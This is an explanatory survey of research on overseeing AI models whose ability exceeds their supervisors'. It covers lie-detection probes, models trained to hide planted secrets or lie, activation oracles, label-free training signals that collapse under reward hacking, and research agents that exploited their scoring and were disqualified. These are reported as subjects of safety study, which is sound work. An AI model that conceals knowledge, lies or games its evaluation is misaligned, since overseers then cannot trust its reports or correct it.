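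Existing probes confuse truth with other people's beliefs. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. A good lie detector should flag a falsehood even if the character believes it. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The researchers recommend training probes on data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts, but building such data requires knowing what is true.

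### Objections to reading beliefs from probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a published method for training probes on statements labelled true or false. After training on other subjects, their probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, but similar probes were only 37–41% accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to 53–60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

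More training data would help with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it wouldn't fix the underlying problem. People can only label statements whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements. Their examples include "true and easily verified online", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". In weak-to-strong training, person X could be the supervisor.

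They also argue that an accurate probe may not show what a model believes. Suppose someone forecasts share prices well by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts use only information from the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't act on them. Similarly, an imitating student might contain, but not use, all the information needed to work out the right answer. A probe that found the truth in such a student could be valuable, since people could use the probe's answers instead of the student's, but it would not show that the student itself tracks the truth.

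In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling a representation a belief:

- accuracy: it is mostly right about claims that the model should know and whose truth people know;
- coherence: it respects logic and doesn't depend on how a claim is worded;
- uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across different subjects;
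- use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against these requirements and got mostly favourable results. Coherence was moderate, but large models met the accuracy requirement well, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training probes on diverse data produced directions that worked across subjects.

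This makes it more plausible that models have something like beliefs, but it doesn't solve the naming problem. If a student imitates a competent and consistent engineer, its representation of the engineer's opinion could meet all four requirements. The representation would be accurate wherever people can check, and the student would use it.

### Changing the supervisor's view

The requirement of use suggests a test for imitation that needs no correct answers:

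1. Collect items on which the supervisor's verdict changes but the truth does not, for example by adding irrelevant sentences that mislead the supervisor. Train a probe on the student's activations to predict the supervisor's verdict.
2. Give the student a new item and change its activations along the probe's direction, so that they represent the opposite verdict.
3. Let the student finish its computation, and see whether its own answer changes.

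The student's answer should change if it is predicting its supervisor and stay the same if it is tracking the truth. The labels in step 1 are the supervisor's own verdicts, so a label-free rule may use them.

Similar edits have worked in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, where changing models' representations of agents' beliefs greatly changed how well the models reasoned about those beliefs. However, using the test to choose between students assumes that the probe has found the supervisor's view, that the edit changes nothing else, and that imitating students rely on this representation.

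The probe might instead have found the direction that represents the truth, especially if the supervisor is usually right. Editing that direction would change the answers of a truth-tracking student and make it look like an imitator. The items in step 1 are meant to prevent this, but as with the padding test, someone has to be sure the truth stayed the same.

Even with the right direction, the edit could affect the student's view of the truth. If s is the direction for the supervisor's view and t the direction for the truth, both scaled to length 1, then moving the activations a distance k along s also moves them k(s · t) along t. If s · t is 0.6, an edit of size 5 moves them 3 units towards the opposite view of the truth. Some overlap is likely, since the truth and a competent supervisor's view usually agree. Removing it would require knowing t, which brings back the naming problem. A large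 edit might also disrupt the student generally. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how often that happens, but they would not reveal the overlap.

The third premise, that imitation depends on the student's representation of the supervisor's view, is probably the weakest. Suppose an engineer always approves code with a certain timing bug. A student trained on the engineer's verdicts might learn to treat such code as correct without representing the engineer at all. Editing its representation of the engineer's view, if it has one, would then change nothing, so a student that copies every one of these mistakes would pass the test. This could easily happen in standard weak-to-strong experiments, where the training data usually don't mention the supervisor. A student might also represent the supervisor's view in several places, so that changing one of them has no effect.

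A student that learned the truth can also fail the test. If it treats the engineer's likely opinion as evidence about difficult code, changing that opinion may reasonably change its answer. A changed answer is therefore some evidence of imitation, while an unchanged one is only weak evidence against it. To find out how often the test is wrong, researchers would need to already know which students imitate.

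### Students trained to be wrong in one context

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 models whose errors they knew in advance. They finetuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed an often-wrong rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects the correct answer, 68.

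The researchers trained probes on the activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe trained this way could learn to track either the correct answer or what the model will say, because the two match in Alice's prompts. They can differ in Bob's prompts, where the best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes that reproduced Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

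Probes on the middle layers gave the most reliable results, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, who used only the last layer and two others near it.

The results are encouraging because they show that a model can keep a usable representation of the truth while giving wrong answers. But the labels still determined what the probes found. Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts didn't simply switch to matching the model's correct output in Alice's prompts, so there too they had learned something other than the model's output. Someone with only weak labels has only the equivalent of Bob's. Unsupervised probes didn't solve this problem. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though the researchers used Alice's labels to decide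 which direction meant "true".

Mallen and colleagues also tested a detector that learns what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flags unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detector needed examples known to be truthful, but no untruthful ones.

These experiments used correct answers to finetune the models on Alice's prompts, train the supervised probes and score the results. The finetuning is the biggest difference from weak-to-strong training, because a student finetuned only on weak labels has no context in which it was trained to tell the truth. It may still represent the truth because of its pretraining, but these experiments don't test that.

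### Planted secrets

In more recent work, researchers hide a known fact in a model and test whether an investigator can recover it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions, and the third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret, with help from various tools.

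The most effective tools didn't need access to the models' internals. One started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Such methods uncovered the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but rarely the secret word. Tools that read activations also helped, but less. As a control, the researchers took the same information from the original models, which had no secrets, and it mostly didn't help.

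The researchers knew the secrets and used them to score the guesses and to tune the methods on separate prompts. They also told the guessing model what kind of secret to look for. In an earlier version of the experiment, they trained two kinds of model without mixing ordinary conversations into the data. This left patterns in the activations that made internal methods unrealistically effective at finding the secret word, so a method's success can depend on how the secret was trained into the model.

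A secret word is also easier to identify than a true belief. If "gold" keeps appearing in a model's activations, an investigator can recognise it as the likely secret. But the answer "correct" looks the same whether it comes from a representation of the truth or of the engineer's opinion.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) copy the model they want to study, insert the original's activations while the copy processes a question, and train the copy to answer correctly. In principle, someone could ask an oracle whether a student's activations represent some code as correct, and then whether they represent the engineer as approving it.

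Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the models with planted secrets. The oracles had never been trained on activations from finetuned models, but they found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did at least as well as the best method that doesn't use internals.

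The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and others required the oracle to predict nearby text, which needs no human labels. But the examples for seven classification tasks, with questions such as "Is this statement true?", took their answers from labelled datasets. An oracle's answer about whether a student believes a statement therefore depends on training with statements whose truth people knew, so the naming problem applies to oracles as well. The researchers also used known secrets to choose between two wordings of each question.

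An oracle might not report what the student represents. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) used a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations, then answered questions from the reconstructed text alone. On half of the tasks, this matched an existing method for describing activations, and the input text partly explained the results on the rest. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier work found that such systems often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. An oracle that did this would only add another judgment of the code, and its errors would probably resemble the student's, since both started as the same model.

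Training an oracle on the student under investigation can backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on activations from models with secret words could become unable to detect particular concepts.

### Explanations without truth labels

Natural language autoencoders come closer to avoiding labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Their training minimises:

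loss = average of ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

The descriptions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Training began with text summaries written by another language model but needed no labels marking statements as true or false.

However, the loss doesn't require words to keep their usual meanings. Suppose the first model wrote "the code is correct" when the student represented the engineer's approval, and "the engineer approves" when it represented correctness. If the second model learned the same swap, the reconstructions would be just as good. Starting from trained language models and penalising large departures from them makes such a swap unlikely, but that is an assumption about how training generalises. The descriptions can also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions.

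There is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the model itself. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical text to three finetuned copies of one model, each with a different secret word. At 12% to 25% of positions in the text, the descriptions named that copy's secret word. Reconstructing the text could not explain this, because the text was the same for all three copies.

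The method also offers another way to run the causal test. Researchers could change "the engineer would pass this" to "the engineer would reject this" in a description, reconstruct activations from both versions, and add the difference to the student's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a model planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Editing the description to mention a mouse changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may have been spread across several words or mattered more at another layer. In a test for imitation, an edit that failed for reasons like these would make an imitator look like a student that had learned the truth.

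To validate the method, they had automated investigators look for the cause of a model's planted misbehaviour. Investigators with access to the descriptions found the cause more often than those using other methods. But they note that they can't check descriptions of what a model really believes against ground truth, because nobody can observe its beliefs. So they tested descriptions of a model suspecting it was being evaluated by checking whether these became rarer when the situation looked more realistic.

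In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to get closer to known beliefs by training 13 models to give false answers while their written reasoning showed that they believed otherwise. The paper also found that most existing models trained to lie did not clearly meet this standard. When prompts told models to lie, all four lie detectors in the study worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

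The detectors did much worse when lying came from training instead of a prompt. A test for imitation could fail in a similar way if it is calibrated on students that researchers deliberately trained to imitate. Students that learn to imitate from ordinary weak labels might differ from the deliberately trained ones as much as trained liars differ from prompted ones, especially if they have learned the supervisor's errors without forming an internal representation of the supervisor.

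## What this means for overseeing models beyond human ability

Researchers need an answer key to measure weak-to-strong generalization, so they mostly study tasks that people can already do. Models that outperform people would differ from today's students in ways that could make the current results too optimistic. Burns and colleagues name two such differences, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage.

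### Better imitators with fewer answers to draw on

Imitation saliency is how readily a model can predict its supervisor. Larger students currently copy fewer errors, but this trend could reverse because future models will probably predict people much better than today's students predict small language models. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. Adults could check the answers, and the models have probably been trained on enough text to predict how children reason.

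Pretraining leakage means that a student may have already seen people do the task well. For example, one benchmark consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained similar ones. The student may then only need the weak labels to identify a task it already knows. People can't write superhuman answers to include in pretraining data, so a model would have to acquire superhuman knowledge in some other way, such as reinforcement learning, and that knowledge might be harder to elicit.

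The chess results show how much pretraining can contribute. The pretraining data included only games between fairly strong players, rated 1800 or higher. Finetuning on labels from very weak supervisors sometimes made the model choose worse moves than it did without any finetuning.

Some evidence suggests that leakage isn't the whole explanation. In the experiment with AlexNet as supervisor, the students had previously learned from images alone, without classification labels. The smaller of the two still reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 56.6% and a ceiling of 63.7%. This suggests that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model has never seen anyone express. But people can easily recognise the objects in these images, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that people lack.

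More recent work suggests that success depends heavily on what a model has already been trained on. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning and replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. On puzzles about graphs, which are rare in pretraining data, they did noticeably worse once half the answers were wrong. Llama models, which had less specialised pretraining, did worse at that level in maths and science too. After training on another 52 billion tokens of maths text, and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, a small Llama model could learn from weak supervision from which it had previously learned nothing.

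Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a simplified mathematical model in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, pretraining has to bring the student close enough to the truth before weak labels can help, and the improvement then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. Pretraining data probably cover tasks beyond human ability badly.

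### Picking the best of many students

Researchers usually test a label-free signal on students that were not selected for their scores on it. An overseer would use the signal to decide which students to keep, and a large search favours any student that scores well, whether or not it has learned the truth.

Sometimes this is fairly harmless. Suppose the students' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the signal estimates each one with an independent error whose standard deviation is 4 points. The signal's standard deviation is then √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. If both the accuracies and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 signals will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 11 points, above average. Only a fifth of that lead is real, because true differences account for 4 of the 20 units of variance. The winner is therefore about 2.2 points better than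 the average student, which is useful but much less than 11 points. Searching among more students adds little. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the best of N such draws is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.0 for 100 students and 4.3 for 10,000.

The outcome is much worse if a few imitators score higher than any truth-tracking student can. Suppose 80% of the students track the truth, and the signal is a coherence score out of 100. Half of the truth-tracking students score 90 and the other half 80. Of the imitators, 95% score 70, but 5% have learned to predict the supervisor so well that they score 99. Truth-tracking students average 85 and imitators about 71, so the signal looks excellent. One student in 100 is a high-scoring imitator, and 19 in 100 are low-scoring ones. The winner of a search over N students tracks the truth if none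 of the N is a high-scoring imitator and they aren't all low-scoring ones:

probability = 0.99^N − 0.19^N

| Students in the search | Chance that the winner tracks the truth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

Picking the student that scores highest on the signal helps a lot with three candidates, but with a thousand it almost always selects an imitator. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that when choosing among a model's answers, the result of picking the top scorer depends only on the average true quality at each rank of the signal. The same mathematics applies to students. A good overall correlation is therefore little evidence that a large search will work, because a large search depends on the very highest ranks. Without correct answers, an overseer could not measure quality at those ranks or know that the search should have stopped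 at three.

An imperfect signal doesn't have to fail this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a signal still ranks candidates perfectly if it overrates them all by the same amount. Errors are dangerous when they favour the candidates at the top. In experiments with trained scoring models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found cases where true quality fell as soon as selection began.

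Giving a pass/fail test to more students makes it more likely that one will pass, but it doesn't make a student that passes more likely to track the truth. This follows from a formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). If 30% of students track the truth, and the test passes 90% of those and 20% of the others, then 27 students in 100 pass correctly and 14 pass by mistake. A student that passes has a 66% chance of tracking the truth, however many are tested.

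### Training on the signal

Training a student to score well on a signal puts even more pressure on the signal than choosing among finished students does. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for giving the majority answer among its own attempts. At first this worked at least as well as training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five label-free rewards and many settings, and nearly all of them eventually failed, with the most stable lasting about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, only 3 answers switched between right and wrong. On the others, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

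Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a model judge its own solutions to school maths problems. The reward was higher when the model assigned a higher probability to a solution being correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result with an answer key, but collapsed when training continued for much longer. By then the solutions contained empty assurances that no other answer was logical, which the model accepted when judging them. Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, because most of them accepted the same assurances.

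The early successes came even though many of the majority answers were wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong votes do little harm if they are unrelated. Each training step combines many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Correct votes push the model in a shared direction, while unrelated errors largely cancel out. In five models, training on majority votes moved the model in an average direction indistinguishable from that of training on correct answers.

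To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, changed it. The result for random flips is encouraging for tasks on which a model's mistakes are unrelated. But widely held misconceptions produce shared mistakes, and those are what an overseer should worry about. Even in the favourable case, the match holds only from step to step, and a full run with correct answers still ended with better results.

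### Research agents with an answer key

The automated study by Wen and colleagues shows how well label-free training methods can work when the search for them has access to the right answers. For about $18,000, nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers. The student had 4 billion parameters and its supervisor had half a billion.

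The agents' methods relied mostly on consistency, confidence and the student's internal representations:

- One method, with a PGR of 0.93, trained a CCS probe and gave more weight to examples on which the probe and the weak label agreed. It then adjusted the student to answer confidently and to prefer the same reply when the two swapped places.
- Another, at 0.78, estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong, and used the strong model's own preferences to correct the labels.
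- A third, at 0.75, trained the student on only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's representations.

These procedures don't use correct answers, and they did far better than the human-tuned methods. But the agents chose among their ideas by PGR, which is computed from correct answers. An overseer without those answers might invent the same methods along with dozens of worse ones, and couldn't use PGR to rank them. The study doesn't test whether a score computed without correct answers would have selected the same methods. The agents also found ways to exploit the scoring, so the researchers had to inspect the results and disqualify some of them.

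The transfer results show why the ranking matters. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied on the student's answers before finetuning, which were much weaker on code. Both methods had looked excellent on chat preferences, and correct answers were needed to discover that the second would do harm on code.

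The label-correcting method's gain on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's initial preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect a better way of asking for those preferences would help, so this result is weak evidence against the method in general.

Anthropic hopes that sufficiently general methods could eventually train models to judge "fuzzier" research tasks, for which no score like PGR exists. The methods would have to carry over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. The maths results make this plausible for some pairs of tasks, but the code results show that it can't be assumed.

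### Evidence an overseer can add

An overseer can replace some assumptions with outside evidence, although each kind of evidence depends on assumptions of its own.

Correct answers are easiest to get for easier questions, and a few may be enough. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by showing the judge the correct answers to just 1% of the training problems. However, those problems were the same kind as the rest, and the model writing the solutions couldn't see which ones they were. If an overseer has answers only to easy questions, those questions differ from the rest, and a student might learn the truth about easy questions and the supervisor's opinion about hard ones.

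Experiments are needed to find out how much answers to easy problems help with harder ones. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, such answers helped with puzzles somewhat harder than those in the training data but not with the hardest. Canavan and colleagues found that combining them with unsupervised probes helped only sometimes.

Items on which the supervisor is known to be wrong are more informative, because a student that copies the supervisor will fail them. Suppose a security team has 20 programs that its engineers approved and that later turned out to be flawed. A student that flags 18 of them has not simply copied the engineers. This evidence supports trusting the student elsewhere only if undiscovered errors resemble the discovered ones. People eventually understood all 20 flaws, so a student that imitates a more careful engineer would also do well. Pretraining leakage could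 also explain the result, because the student may have read reports of those flaws.

A team could also create such items, for instance by giving an engineer five minutes to judge code that specialists have studied for a week. The team would then have to assume that the hurried engineer's mistakes resemble those specialists make on harder code.

Students can be tested on outcomes that arrive later without anyone knowing the answers in advance. If a student predicts which of 50 chemical compounds will pass a laboratory test, the test can show that the student was right even where every chemist disagreed, and the student can't have read the results beforehand. But some outcomes take decades, and others, such as the failure of a safety system, arrive too late to be useful. The measured outcome can also differ from what people care about. In the vault example, a model could predict every camera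 image correctly and still not report that the diamond was gone. Overseers would have to assume that students that do well on quick outcomes also do well on slow ones.

### What a proof checker can settle

Formal proof checkers provide the strongest outside evidence. He et al. argue that external checks are more promising than a model's own confidence, because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as models improve.

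A striking example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge produced it with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts, there was no human-readable paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless certified the proof a day later, on four grounds:

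1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

None of this depends on whether Claude is honest, whether it tends to imitate people, or how it found the proof. People had to understand the statement and trust the checkers, but didn't have to follow the proof. Selection pressure also does little harm. A search over a million candidate proofs won't produce a false one that passes unless it finds a bug in a checker, and using several independent checkers makes that much less likely. Torres notes that the checks don't explain the proof, so mathematicians still have a lot of work to do to understand it.

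The first of the four grounds is the hardest to extend to other fields, because it requires people to agree on a formal statement of what is being checked. A checker can establish that a program never reads outside its own memory if someone states that property precisely. But nobody has a complete formal statement of what it means for a program to do what the user wanted, a summary to treat the evidence fairly, a research plan to be sensible, or a model to be honest about its own aims. Burns and colleagues list safety, honesty, instruction following and code security among the abilities they most want to draw out of superhuman models, and only parts of these could be stated as theorems.

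### Training with a description of the overseer

For tasks without such a check, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model how good the feedback it receives is. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, including traits such as political leaning or how easily it is misled. When people use the finished model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. The hope is that the model learns to link its behaviour to the description, and so doesn't reproduce the training evaluators' known faults when the description no longer mentions them.

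In one experiment, researchers trained a model on political writing, with each example labelled by its progressive or conservative slant. With a prompt describing an unbiased evaluator, the model treated the two sides even-handedly on 64.8% of test pairs, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same data. Shuffled labels gave 49.4%, so the extra text alone didn't help. The original model, which had seen none of the slanted data, scored 82%, so the method prevented about half of the drop caused by ordinary training.

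In another experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing earned a reward of s, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale based on s. When the prompt described an evaluator that couldn't be misled, the trained model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The method worked well for six of the nine random seeds and failed for the other three.

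Both small experiments gave promising results, but they were easier than the problem an overseer would face. In one, the unbiased view lies between the progressive and conservative views in the training data. In the arithmetic experiment, s was below 1 about half the time, so the model had often earned more by telling the truth. People supervising a superhuman model may have no feedback that rewards the truth on the hardest questions. They would also need to tell which seeds succeeded, which is easy with one-digit sums but is the original problem again when nobody knows the answers.

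Harris and colleagues discuss two further assumptions. The first is that overseers can describe the faults in their feedback better than they can correct them, which seems plausible for a known bias but not for a misconception they don't know they have. The second is that the model follows the description of an ideal evaluator instead of inferring what the real evaluators would reward. They expect that it will to some extent, but they are uncertain.

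### When a better student is enough

Some decisions only require a student that does better than its supervisor. Suppose a company can review 100 of the 10,000 changes made to its code each month, and a student chooses which ones. If its choices lead to more flaws being found than the engineers' current method does, the student is worth using, even if it shares the engineers' blind spots. A person still reviews its selections, and the flaws it misses may well have been missed anyway. Checking a few hundred cases where the student and the engineers disagree could provide enough evidence that the student does better. If the stakes are low, it may even be reasonable to rely on the general finding that strong students usually beat weak supervisors.

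Other decisions, such as letting code run without review, require assurance. If an overseer checks n independent cases and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The checked cases also have to be representative of the cases the student will face, which is impossible if nobody is able to check some of the cases it will face. Burns and colleagues write that good benchmark results alone won't justify enough trust for high-stakes uses, and that researchers will also need to understand when and why their methods work. Tests of a student's internals might contribute to that understanding, though they currently have the same difficulty telling truth from opinion.

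Using a student to train other models also requires assurance, because those models are then trained to satisfy the student's verdicts. Burns and colleagues distinguish this from using a student as an "oracle" that people consult, which they think might be useful even if the student isn't entirely robust. Suppose engineers catch 80 of every 100 flaws that occur naturally, and a student catches 90. The student is clearly the better adviser. But if a second model learns to write code that the student approves, training may steer it towards the kinds of flaw that the student misses, and almost all the flaws in its code could be of those kinds. The student's 90% catch rate would then no longer hold.

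An overseer who can't get enough evidence for a decision can sometimes ask the model for something people can check instead. A model that can't be trusted to say whether a program is safe may still be able to prove that the program has a specific property, or find an input that makes it fail, and people can check either without trusting the model. Requiring a person to approve every verdict is a weaker safeguard because it adds little protection against flaws the person can't recognise.
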